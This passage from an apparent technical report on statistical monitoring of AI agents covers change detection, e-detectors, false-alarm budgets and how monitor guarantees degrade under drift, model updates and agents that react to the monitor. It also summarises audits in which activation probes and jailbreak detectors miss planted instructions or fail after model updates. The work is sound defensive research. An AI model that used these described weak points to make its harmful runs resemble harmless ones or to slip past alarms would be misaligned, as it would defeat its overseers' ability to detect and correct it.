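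Timans and colleagues point out that rolling risk control uses its evidence to move the threshold, whereas a betting test of risk would use it to raise an alarm. Operators can preserve this evidence by recording the threshold over time, and can investigate when it climbs steadily. They can also cap the threshold, for example at 0.9. Once the threshold reaches the cap, the bound on false alarms no longer applies and reviewers may get more alarms than planned, but decoys and mistaken verdicts can't push the threshold high enough to stop all alarms.

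## Which error rate a monitor that never stops can promise

The methods described so far limit the share of alarms that are false, the chance of ever raising a false alarm, or how often false alarms occur. An operator can reasonably ask for any of these limits within a single agent run, because the run ends. But a deployment may go on for years, and a monitor that raises false alarms at any steady rate, however low, will eventually raise one if it runs forever. The designer of a long-running monitor therefore has to decide which quantity to limit.

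### Average run length

The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. "Run" here means a stretch of monitoring, not an agent's run. An observation can be a step, a finished run or a reviewed run, so an ARL is hard to interpret without converting it into time. At a million runs a day, a monitor that scores every run and has an ARL of 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 14 minutes. With the same ARL, a test of risk that uses only 1,000 reviewed runs a day raises one about every 10 days.

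Factories adopted this way of thinking early. The first control charts, from the 1920s, raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) explains that such charts can be very slow to detect small changes because they ignore all earlier measurements. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a procedure that accumulates evidence across measurements, now called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum").

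### Evidence that restarts at every observation

In an ordinary e-process, losses from a long safe period delay detection when harm finally starts. CUSUM avoids this by never carrying a loss forward. If L_t is the payoff per dollar on observation t, the evidence is

M_t = L_t × max(M_(t − 1), 1).

A related procedure, Shiryaev-Roberts, uses

M_t = L_t × (M_(t − 1) + 1).

Both start at zero and raise an alarm when M_t reaches a threshold b.

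These formulas track the wealth of imaginary bettors. A new bettor arrives with $1 before every observation, and all bettors stake everything they have on the same bet. The Shiryaev-Roberts value is their total wealth, and the CUSUM value is the wealth of the richest bettor. Whenever the change comes, one bettor has just arrived and has not yet lost any money.

If nothing has changed, the bettors can't expect to profit, so on average their total wealth is at most the dollars they brought, one per observation. When the total reaches b, they must on average have brought at least b dollars, so the ARL is at least b. The richest bettor never has more than the total, so CUSUM with the same threshold also has an ARL of at least b.

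*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turned this property into a definition. An e-detector is a nonnegative running value whose expectation, whenever one chooses to stop, is at most the expected number of observations so far. It may therefore grow by 1 per observation on average, whereas an e-process must stay at or below 1 on average. The observations can depend on one another, and their distribution can be unknown. In one example, Shin and colleagues monitored the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that margins never exceed 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before any improvement. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

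Restarting can make detection much faster. In the earlier betting test of risk, the larger bet needed 737 harmful runs in a row to reach $100 after 10,000 harmless ones. CUSUM with the same bet needs two to reach a threshold of 100, however long the safe period was. But that threshold no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. It only ensures an ARL of at least 100 observations, which few operators would accept. With a threshold of 10,000, CUSUM needs four harmful runs in a row and Shiryaev-Roberts needs three.

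A longer ARL adds little delay. Halme and Koivunen report that the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. In the earlier bell-curve example, where harmful behavior raises the scores by half a standard deviation, detection takes about 74 observations with an ARL of 10,000, and each tenfold increase in the ARL adds about 18.

### Why a finite average run length conflicts with the FDR

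An operator might hope to combine a long ARL with a limit on the share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this is impossible if the limit has to hold whenever someone stops to look. The proof is short:

1. Suppose nothing ever changes and the ARL is finite. A waiting time with a finite average is itself finite with probability 1, so the monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually.
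2. Someone who stops at that first alarm sees only false alarms, because there was nothing to detect.
3. The share of false alarms at that moment is always 1, so the FDR is 1.

Raising the ARL from 10,000 to 10 million delays the first alarm on average but doesn't change the share. Conversely, to keep its FDR at or below 10% at every possible stopping time, a monitor must have at least a 90% chance of never raising an alarm when nothing changes, which makes its ARL infinite.

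Controlling the FDR only at fixed times avoids the conflict but, as noted earlier, may not protect people who look when an alarm arrives. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a procedure of this kind, by Gandy and Lau, on 100 simulated data streams in which nothing changed. At observations 100, 200 and 400, its FDR was close to the 5% target each time. At the first alarm within those 400 observations, it was 91%. (It wasn't 100% because some simulations had no alarm, which counts as zero.)

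### The cost of never raising a false alarm

Some designers may still prefer to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%. This works for a test that ends, but on an endless stream the 10% has to cover every future observation. The chances that the first false alarm falls in each successive window of 1,000 observations can add up to at most 10%, so they must shrink toward zero. The monitor must therefore require increasingly strong evidence to raise an alarm.

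All the bettors who will ever arrive must share a single dollar to keep their total wealth at or below $1 on average. Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest giving the bettor who starts at observation j a stake of 1 / (j × (j + 1)) dollars, since these amounts add up to exactly 1. A bettor who starts at observation 10,000 then has about a hundred-millionth of a dollar and must multiply it about a billionfold to reach $10, the threshold for a 10% limit.

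In the bell-curve example, the bettor who arrives just as the change happens typically needs this many observations to trigger an alarm:

| Change begins at observation | Chance of any false alarm at most 10% | ARL of at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 166 | 74 |
| 1,000,000 | 239 | 74 |

Bettors who start slightly earlier or later also contribute, so the actual delays are somewhat shorter. The values in the middle column grow slowly but have no upper limit. Halme and Koivunen describe the same problem in older procedures that control the FDR at all times by raising thresholds as monitoring continues. They consider even a finite worst-case average delay infeasible under such strict FDR control.

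An agent's behavior is most likely to change late in monitoring. A model update or an attack can come after months of normal work, and an alarm should be no harder to trigger then than on the first day.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that lets the permitted error grow with time. Their measure, error over patience, divides the error at the moment someone stops by the expected number of observations until then:

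error over patience = highest possible value of (error when monitoring stops) / (expected number of observations).

The highest value is taken over all possible change times and all stopping rules with a finite expected duration. The error can be the FDR, the chance of any false alarm, or the expected number of false alarms.

Suppose an operator accepts an FDR of 0.1 over a stretch of monitoring expected to last 10,000 observations. The limit on error over patience is then

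α = 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.00001.

The operator may stop at the first alarm, at the third, or when the reviewers go home, as long as the expected duration is at most 10,000 observations. If nothing has changed, the chance of having any alarm on the list at that moment is at most 10%. The ARL is at least 1/α, or 100,000. But someone prepared to wait 50,000 observations has a limit of only 50%, and for a wait of 100,000 the limit is 100% and says nothing. (The decaying-memory FDR makes a similar concession by giving old alarms less weight.)

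To monitor K streams, such as K agents, their procedure keeps one e-detector for each. It flags the r streams with the most evidence, where r is the largest number for which the r-th highest e-detector value is at least K / (αr). By the same argument as in the proof for e-LOND, each falsely flagged stream adds at most α/K times its evidence to the share of false alarms. On average, that evidence is at most the expected monitoring time, rather than at most 1 as in e-LOND, so the K streams together add at most α times the expected time. The streams may depend on one another, as long as each e-detector remains valid for someone who watches all the streams.

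Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams for 400 observations, with a 5% error budget. In some simulations, the average of 10 or 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation at observation 101. They measured how long each method took to flag 80% of the changed streams:

| Method | Chance of any alarm when nothing changed | Delay with 10 changed streams | Delay with 50 changed streams |
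|---|---|---|---|
| Their procedure, limiting the FDR over patience | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| Their stricter version, limiting the number of false alarms over patience | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| FDR control at fixed times | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |
| Separate e-detectors, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |

The uncorrected e-detectors were fast, but they almost always raised a false alarm. The first procedure detects changes faster when many streams change, because each flagged stream lowers the evidence required to flag the next. An agent can therefore be flagged on weak evidence because other agents misbehaved.

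Methods that assume how often changes occur can detect them faster, but only if the assumption is right. One Bayesian method assumed that about half the streams would change. Its FDR at the first alarm was 3.8% when about half did, within the 5% target, but 95% when none changed.

The new procedures also kept the FDR well below 5% in simulations with heavy-tailed data, correlated streams and counts that depended on earlier counts. But each simulated stream changed at most once, and the model of normal behavior was correct.

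### No bunching at the start

The ARL is only an average, so a monitor with a high ARL can still often raise false alarms early. Suppose a monitor flips a fair coin when it starts, then raises an alarm at the first observation if the coin lands heads and at observation 19,999 if it lands tails. Its ARL is exactly 10,000, but half of all deployments begin with a false alarm.

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that monitors based on e-detectors can't behave this way. If an e-detector raises an alarm at threshold b, then when nothing has changed,

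P(alarm by observation t) ≤ t/b.

With an alarm threshold of b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 observations is at most 1%. To prove this, suppose monitoring stops at the first alarm or at observation t, whichever comes first. The e-detector's expected value at that moment is at most t. Its value is at least b if an alarm has occurred, so the probability of a false alarm by observation t is at most t/b.

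The bound also holds if t depends on the data. If an operator watches longer on days that look suspicious and stops early on quiet ones, the chance of a false alarm is still at most the expected watching time divided by b. Ramdas calls this the optional-horizon inequality. He also proves the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying it is equivalent to some e-detector crossing a threshold.

An operator who is most worried about the start of a deployment might deliberately break this limit. Ramdas gives an example with an ARL of 100 and a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation. If a change of one standard deviation is present from the start, this chart detects it on the first observation 39% of the time, while no rule that satisfies the inequality can exceed about 9%. Afterward the chart has to be stricter about raising alarms to preserve its ARL, and its worst-case average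 delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. That could be a good trade for a new model version that may be harmful from its first run, although one in 10 launches of a harmless version would start with a false alarm.

### False alarms across a fleet

An ARL that seems long enough for one agent can be far too short for a thousand. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 agents separately, each with an ARL of 10,000 observations, and restarts each monitor after a false alarm. If each agent contributes one observation per round, the fleet averages 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 false alarms per round, or about one every 10 rounds. At 100 observations per agent per day, reviewers get about 10 false alarms a day.

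This average doesn't require the agents to be independent, because expected numbers add up either way. But dependence affects when the false alarms occur. A shared tool that breaks once every 1,000 rounds could cause 100 false alarms at once and none in between, and the average would still be one every 10 rounds.

The early-alarm guarantee also matters more here. With the coin-flipping monitor, about 500 of the 1,000 agents would raise a false alarm in the first round. With e-detectors, the expected number in that round is at most 0.1. But the optional-horizon inequality doesn't prevent false alarms from bunching in later rounds. As Ramdas notes, a rule that always raises its alarm at exactly observation b satisfies it. If a company started 1,000 such monitors together, all of them would go off in round 10,000. Ruling this out for a single monitor requires a stricter condition, that the chance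 of a false alarm at the next observation is at most 1/b whatever has happened so far.

To reduce the fleet's false alarms to one every 10,000 rounds, the company could raise each agent's ARL to 10 million. In the bell-curve example, this would lengthen the delay from about 74 observations to about 129. Controlling error over patience is stricter. With α = 0.00001 and 1,000 agents, the procedure flags a lone agent only when its evidence reaches 100 million, and flags 10 agents together only when the evidence for each reaches 10 million.

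The company can detect a change much faster if it doesn't need to know which streams changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared methods at an ARL of about 1,000 on 50 streams, half of which changed by 0.4 standard deviations. Their own procedure, which has to identify the changed streams, took about 27 observations to raise its first alarm. A method that adds up the CUSUM values of all streams took eight. A pooled alarm like this works well for detecting a faulty model update, which tends to affect many agents at once. If a single agent has gone wrong, pooling helps much less, and someone still has to find the agent.

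### What happens after an alarm

The ARL describes the wait for the first false alarm, but most monitors keep running after it. The simplest approach is to investigate the alarm, reset the evidence to zero and continue. If every bet remains fair given everything that came before, the wait for each later false alarm also averages at least b observations. The expected number of false alarms is then at most the expected monitoring time divided by b. Ramdas shows that, under such a limit, the wait for the tenth false alarm averages at least 10 × b observations.

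Resetting is safe only if someone has dealt with the cause of the alarm. If a harmful agent keeps working, the evidence against it builds up again and the alarm returns after roughly the original delay, so a reset gives the agent that much more time to do damage.

The guarantee for error over patience applies to the list of streams that the procedure flags at the moment someone stops, so it doesn't automatically cover repeated alarms. A stream can drop off that list when its evidence falls. A team that keeps every past alarm in a queue therefore has a different list, which may contain a larger share of false alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave two related cases to future work: streams that change more than once, and streams that operators permanently remove after flagging them. Agents that operators suspend and later restart could involve both.

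After a benign alarm, the operator may also need a new baseline. Xie points out that when a change is detected, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) sets limits for a numerical summary of a group of agents' behavior in two ways, using fixed limits from an initial period when behavior is stable and adaptive limits from a moving window of recent observations when the system drifts naturally.

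Both choices affect the ARL. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the monitor raises an alarm when one falls more than three standard deviations above or below the average. The ARL is then about 370. If a short initial period gives an estimate of the standard deviation that is 10% too low, the ARL drops to about 144. A moving window corrects such errors over time, but slowly growing harm can also become part of the baseline and go undetected. A test of risk needs no new baseline after a benign alarm.

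Fleets also gain and lose agents. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) models this for sensors that someone can switch on and off at any time. Its method controls the FDR among the active sensors at any time fixed in advance. For agents, this guarantee would cover a list that reviewers check every day at noon, but not a decision to investigate as soon as the first alarm arrives.

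If each agent has its own monitor, the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of agents. Going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 doubles the false alarms unless the company also doubles the threshold, which adds only about six observations of delay in the bell-curve example. Frequent replacement is a bigger problem. If the company replaces each agent after 50 observations and starts the evidence again from zero, a monitor that typically needs 74 observations will miss most harmful agents. The company could avoid this by carrying the evidence over to the replacement or pooling it by model version, but an alarm would then no longer identify a single agent.

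## How each guarantee degrades when normal behavior moves

Most of these error limits depend on an assumption about harmless runs, such as how their scores are distributed or how large their e-values are on average. Researchers disagree about how well the limits hold when harmless behavior has changed since calibration. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that small departures from exchangeability weaken the guarantee only slightly. Xie warns that operators may have to suspend their old guarantees after a change. Both can be right, because a shift that barely affects the false alarm rate at a 10% target can multiply it at a 0.1% target.

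### What a shift can do to a false alarm rate

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Suppose the scores of today's harmless runs are within a distance ε of last month's. "The score exceeds the threshold" is one such event, so a false alarm rate of α can rise to at most

α + ε.

With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the false alarm rate is 0.011, so a company with a million runs a day could go from 1,000 false alarms to 11,000. A single new tool could raise the rate to about this limit if it appeared in 1% of harmless runs and all of those runs triggered an alarm, even with the other 99% unchanged. If the target were 10% instead of 0.1%, the same tool would raise the rate only to about 11%.

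The bound can also be far higher than the actual false alarm rate. In the earlier example, where harmless scores follow a bell curve and rise by half a standard deviation, the total variation distance is about 0.2, so the bound allows a false alarm rate of 20%, while the actual rate is 0.5%.

A limit on the likelihood ratio says more about low thresholds. Suppose no score is more than c times as likely among today's harmless runs as it was last month. Adding up the probabilities of all scores above the threshold gives a false alarm rate of at most

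c × α.

If c is 2, a rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.2%. But this assumption is stronger, and it fails in both examples above. The new tool makes scores above the threshold 11 times as common. On the bell curve, no finite c is large enough, because the ratio keeps growing for higher scores. The shift of half a standard deviation multiplies alarms by about five if the threshold was set to flag one in 1,000 normal scores, and by about ten if it was set to flag one in a million.

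Online control of the false discovery rate (FDR) often uses thresholds that low. Total variation gives no useful limit there, since ε = 0.01 could add 10,000 false alarms in a million tests however strict the thresholds are. If the likelihood ratio is bounded by c, each harmless run triggers an alarm with probability at most c times its threshold. The FDR is then at most c × α if the method's other assumptions hold. For example, if c is 3, a 10% target becomes a 30% limit.

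### Errors that multiply within a run

An e-process multiplies one factor per step, so small errors compound. Suppose each factor averages 1.01 in harmless runs, given the earlier steps, instead of 1. Dividing the wealth after t steps by 1.01^t makes the game fair again, and Ville's inequality then gives

Pr(wealth reaches 1/α by step t) ≤ α × 1.01^t.

With α = 0.01, the limit is about 2% after 70 steps and 7.3% after 200. After about 463 steps it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

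An empty bound doesn't mean that a false alarm is likely. In the earlier bet on flagged steps, the average factor reaches 1.01 when the share of steps flagged in harmless runs rises from 10% to just 10.3%. Wealth still shrinks in most runs, because rare large gains are what raise the average. Wealth raised to the power 0.97 is very nearly a fair game again, and applying Ville's inequality to that quantity limits the chance of ever reaching $100 to about 1.2%, even in an endless run. The same calculation for larger shifts, each with its own power, gives:

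| Share of steps flagged in harmless runs | Limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% (as assumed) | 1% |
| 10.3% | 1.2% |
| 15% | 8% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 23% or more | none; a long enough run will trigger one |

This bet still works when errors are small, but it fails quickly as they grow. A designer can run the same calculation for any bet before deployment to find how far harmless behavior can move before the alarm becomes useless.

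Step-level errors also affect methods that use the run's final e-value. If each factor averages 1.01, a harmless run of 100 steps has an average e-value of about 2.7. In e-LOND's proof, each harmless run adds to the FDR in proportion to its average e-value, so a 10% limit becomes about 27%. The guarantee on average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm, weakens more. For an e-detector with a threshold of 10,000, the same argument lowers it from 10,000 observations to about 370.

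### Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability

The α + ε bound assumes all calibration runs come from one distribution. In practice, they may span several months and model versions. Barber and colleagues allow every run to come from a different distribution and let the operator weight some runs more than others.

Let Z be the list of calibration runs followed by the new run, and let Z^i be the same list after the new run trades places with calibration run i. If the runs are exchangeable, Z and Z^i have the same distribution. If they aren't, the false alarm rate is at most

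α + (sum over i of w_i × distance between Z and Z^i) / (1 + sum of the w_i),

where w_i, between 0 and 1, is the weight of calibration run i, and the distance is again total variation. Equal weights of 1 give the ordinary conformal threshold. When the runs are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between run i and the new run.

The distances can be computed from the scores alone, which matters for agents because a new tool can change nearly everything about a run without changing its score. For example, if the monitor scores only shell commands, a redesigned web search tool doesn't weaken the bound unless it also changes those commands.

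The weights let an operator rely more on recent runs. Suppose the weight falls by a factor ρ, slightly below 1, with each run of age. Barber and colleagues work out two cases for independent runs:

- If the distribution drifts by at most ε per run, the false alarm rate rises by at most 2ε / (1 − ρ).
- If it changed abruptly k runs ago and has been stable since, the rate rises by at most ρ^k.

With ρ = 0.999, the method relies mostly on the last 1,000 or so calibration runs. A drift of one in a million per run could then add 0.2 percentage points to the false alarm rate. That is a small increase for a 5% target, but it could bring the rate to three times a 0.1% target. If a team confirms 1,000 harmless runs a day, the false alarm rate could still be 37 percentage points above target one day after an abrupt change. It would take about a week for the possible excess to fall to 0.1 points.

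A shorter memory would speed this up, but a low target requires a long one. The new run counts as a possible alarm with its own share of the total weight, which is at least 1 − ρ. If that share exceeds α, the threshold becomes infinite, so 1 − ρ can be at most α. The drift term is therefore at least 2ε/α, and to keep it below α, drift must stay below α²/2 per run. For a 0.1% target, that limit is one in two million. A 5% target tolerates drift 2,500 times as fast.

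Barber and colleagues also tested the weights on real data with known drift. They forecast how much electricity would flow between two Australian states, using ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over about two and a half years, ordinary conformal ranges contained it 85.2% of the time and weighted ranges 89.0%, though the weighted ranges were about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, the ordinary ranges contained the true value 89.9% of the time, so drift accounts for nearly all of the ordinary method's shortfall.

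*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to conformal risk control. Neither version can be used to predict whether a shift will raise or lower the error rate. Barber and colleagues point out that if new runs are nothing like the calibration runs, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

These bounds are useful only with an estimate of ε or c, which operators rarely have. Tests on new data show how large the shifts can be. Gao audited monitors that use a small classifier, or probe, to score a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

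For each of four settings, Gao trained a probe, a monitor that used only visible text and similar information, and a joint monitor that combined the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases, using order statistics at 95% confidence, and froze them before applying them to the test data. The joint monitors gave these results:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration cases | 5% target: false alarms / caught | 10% target: false alarms / caught |
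|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR | whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will carry out an attacker's planted instruction | 100 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser task will fail | 23 | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |

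ST-WebAgentBench had too few calibration cases to set any threshold. The false alarm limits held in the first two settings. On LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but the joint monitor stayed within both targets on the 762 new requests too. The text-only monitor reached 11.8% on LASR, slightly above the 10% target.

On AgentDojo, all three primary monitors had false-alarm rates above the 10% target, ranging from 18.7% to 20.0%. The probe raised 14 false alarms in 75 harmless cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.17%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Only the users' tasks were new, while the agent, the monitor and the threshold stayed the same.

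The same probe raised no false alarms at the 5% target. Its two thresholds were the second and fifth highest of the 100 calibration scores, and all 14 cases scored between them. An operator who checked only the 5% target would have seen no sign of a shift.

Gao also tested a probe that averaged the activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.92, meaning a random harmful attempt scored higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time. Yet it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt at the 5% setting, and only four at the 10% setting.

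This can happen despite a high AUROC because AUROC averages over all thresholds. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold with a false alarm rate below 8% catches no harmful cases. Gao also computed the AgentDojo AUROC on single attempts, while the other AgentDojo figure is based on cases of up to ten attempts at the same task. A case triggered a false alarm if any harmless attempt in it scored too high, so limiting false alarms required a higher threshold than it would for single attempts.

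When Gao later recalibrated the joint monitor using only the first attempt at each task, its false alarm rate at the 10% target was 11.8% instead of 20.0%. This check covered only 34 harmless cases, too few to establish whether repeated attempts caused the excess.

The audit's AgentDojo test had 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and covered only one kind of attack on one small model. The first two settings reused data from which Gao had already seen results. Gao didn't choose the four settings at random, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

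### Monitors after a model update

The AgentDojo test used new tasks with an unchanged model. Updating the model can degrade a probe more, because it changes the activations the probe reads. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, so this problem affects systems in use.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze them, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests a model should refuse. There were 12 kinds of update. Some were quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Duan counted how often a probe's AUROC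 fell by at least 0.05, and how often it ended below 0.70:

| Update | Tests | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 240 | 54% | 14% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. The refusal probe stayed fairly stable even when the model's refusals were fine-tuned, so an operator can't assume that the probe closest to the retrained behavior will degrade most.

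Across all updates, the detection rate of the typical probe for high-stakes requests fell by about 12 percentage points at a 1% false alarm rate. For harmful requests, it fell by 10 points. Because these comparisons hold the false alarm rate fixed, recalibrating the threshold wouldn't restore the lost detection. These comparisons don't measure how many false alarms the old threshold would raise on the new model.

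After the update, the information was usually still present in a different form. In 42 tests, new probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried keeping the original probes, running the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, the original probe met Duan's standard for repair in all 111 cases that needed one.

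That standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Neither condition guarantees the old false alarm rate, so an operator who repairs a probe this way should still recalibrate its threshold. The updates also kept each model's architecture. A model with a new architecture may have no layers that correspond to the old ones, and the operator would then have to train a new probe.

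### New tasks and new users

Monitors also encounter data unlike their calibration set even when the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The study set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 instructions from a curated set, then applied it to messages from real chatbot users. One detector's false alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was protecting. The highest figure implies a total variation distance of roughly 0.2 between the two sets of scores, about 20 times the shift in the first example.

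On a second collection of real messages, thresholds set on the curated prompts produced more false alarms than the target allowed in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real messages came closer to the target on the other, though they did not match it exactly. Calibrating on real messages lowered the first detector's false alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, the average share of attacks it caught fell from 97% to 57%, because much of its earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low for real users.

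Small changes in a threshold can also greatly change the share of attacks a detector catches. On Llama-2, the recalibrated detector caught 11% of one type of attack at a 5.4% false alarm rate and all of them at 7.6%. If harmless scores drift and the operator recalibrates to keep the false alarm rate constant, a single adjustment could stop the detector from catching such attacks.

A guardrail for agents that pass messages to one another had a similar problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail that flags an email reply if it closely resembles earlier messages, since the resemblance could mean that the reply is passing on a planted instruction. The calibrated threshold gave no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies. On 192 replies to the same kinds of request, built from new templates, it gave 15 false alarms when one OpenAI model wrote the replies and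 69 when another did. The guardrail also caught only one of the 19 replies that did pass the instruction on.

The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, so they contained much less information than 192 independent replies would have. The score was also a poor measure of the harm, because many of the legitimate requests asked the agent to quote or reuse an earlier message, and a good reply to such a request necessarily resembles that message.

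A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its calibration still holds. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applied network-traffic classifiers to another dataset. Two were still right 77% to 78% of the time, but their confidence had dropped so far that no answer passed the calibrated cutoff. As a result, a method meant to include the right answer 90% of the time never included it. This failure is easy to notice without labels because the system returns empty answers.

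Tools for detecting shifts also need representative calibration data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses a test that compares the distribution of recent scores with a reference distribution. The test's false alarms rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

Some guarantees still hold when calibration and deployment don't match because the false alarm rate was below its target to begin with. *ConfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for agents that decide when machines need maintenance. In simulations with a 5% target, the monitor wrongly rejected 2.1% to 3.4% of healthy data on average when calibration matched deployment. When the machines switched between operating conditions absent from calibration, the average was 4.0%, still below the target, though one of the 10 repetitions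 reached 6.1%.

### Which guarantees survive which changes

Gradual drift is harder to handle when alarms influence what happens next, as when a blocked agent tries another route. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safety guarantees for agents that use tools, notes that changes in a task's state during a single run can break exchangeability. The drift and changepoint formulas of Barber and colleagues assume independent runs, so they don't cover such feedback.

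Every false alarm guarantee can still hold when an agent reacts to the monitor, because the guarantees concern only harmless runs and hold as long as those runs score no higher than before. But if the agent's harmful runs start to look like its harmless ones, power falls toward the false alarm rate, even though false alarms stay within their limit. Schirmer and colleagues note that calibrating a monitor does not fix any weakness its underlying score has against deliberate evasion. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, examines how growing capabilities could weaken oversight more broadly.

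In the table, α is the original limit, ε is the total variation distance and c is the largest likelihood ratio. The last two rows assume that human verdicts are correct. The betting test also assumes that the verdicts cover a representative sample of runs, and the adjusted threshold assumes that they arrive without delay.

| What the method limits | Benign novelty | Dependence between runs | Model update | Gradual drift with feedback | Agent that reacts to the monitor |
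|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate (fixed calibrated threshold) | Rises to at most α + ε, or c × α | Average bound holds if runs are exchangeable; 95% confidence requires independence | Lost until recalibration | Weakens as calibration data get older | Holds, but power can collapse |
| FDR from p-values (LORD++) | Rises to at most c × α | Lost in general | Lost until recalibration | Lost; false alarms also loosen later thresholds | Holds, but power can collapse |
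| FDR from e-values (e-LOND) | Rises in proportion to the average e-value | Holds | Lost unless e-values still average at most 1 | Weakens as the average e-value rises | Holds, but power can collapse |
| Chance of a false alarm within a run (e-process) | Weakens with every step | Holds for each run | Lost unless the bets are still fair | Holds only while each bet is fair given the past | Holds, but evidence may never build up |
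| Average run length (e-detector) | Can fall sharply | Holds if each bet is fair given the past | Lost unless the bets are still fair | Holds only while each bet is fair given the past | Holds, but evidence may never build up |
| Chance of an alarm while risk is within its limit (betting test of risk) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, but reviewers must recognize the harm |
| Long-run frequency of false alarms (adjusted threshold) | Holds on average | Holds on average | Holds on average | Holds on average | Holds on average, but power can collapse |

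## What a false alarm costs and how large the alarm budget should be

Where an operator should set the limit on false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists automated safeguards and human review as possible responses. When an automatic block in Claude Code is mistaken, the agent usually has to retry once, while a false alarm sent to a security team takes up part of someone's working day.

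### When an alarm is worth raising

Let p be the probability that a run is harmful, given what the monitor has seen. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning the damage that an alarm would have prevented. An alarm is a mistake only if the run is harmless, so raising one costs (1 − p) × F on average. Not raising one costs p × M. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

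p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a harmful run does $100,000 of damage if nobody intervenes. A log helps investigators recover 1% of that, a review soon after the run prevents half, and a block or a stop prevents all of it. With some assumed costs for false alarms, the rule gives:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Damage a true alarm prevents | Worthwhile above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the run | $0.001 | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
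| Block one action and let the agent retry | $1 | $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Send the run to a reviewer | $20 | $50,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Stop the run until a person responds | $100 | $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

At the company in the earlier example, one run in 100,000 is harmful. That is already above the threshold for logging, so the company should log every run. A review is worthwhile only if the monitor's score multiplies the odds of harm by at least 40, and stopping a run only if it multiplies them by at least 100. Blocking a single action requires less evidence than a review, because a retry is a smaller loss than 10 minutes of an engineer's time.

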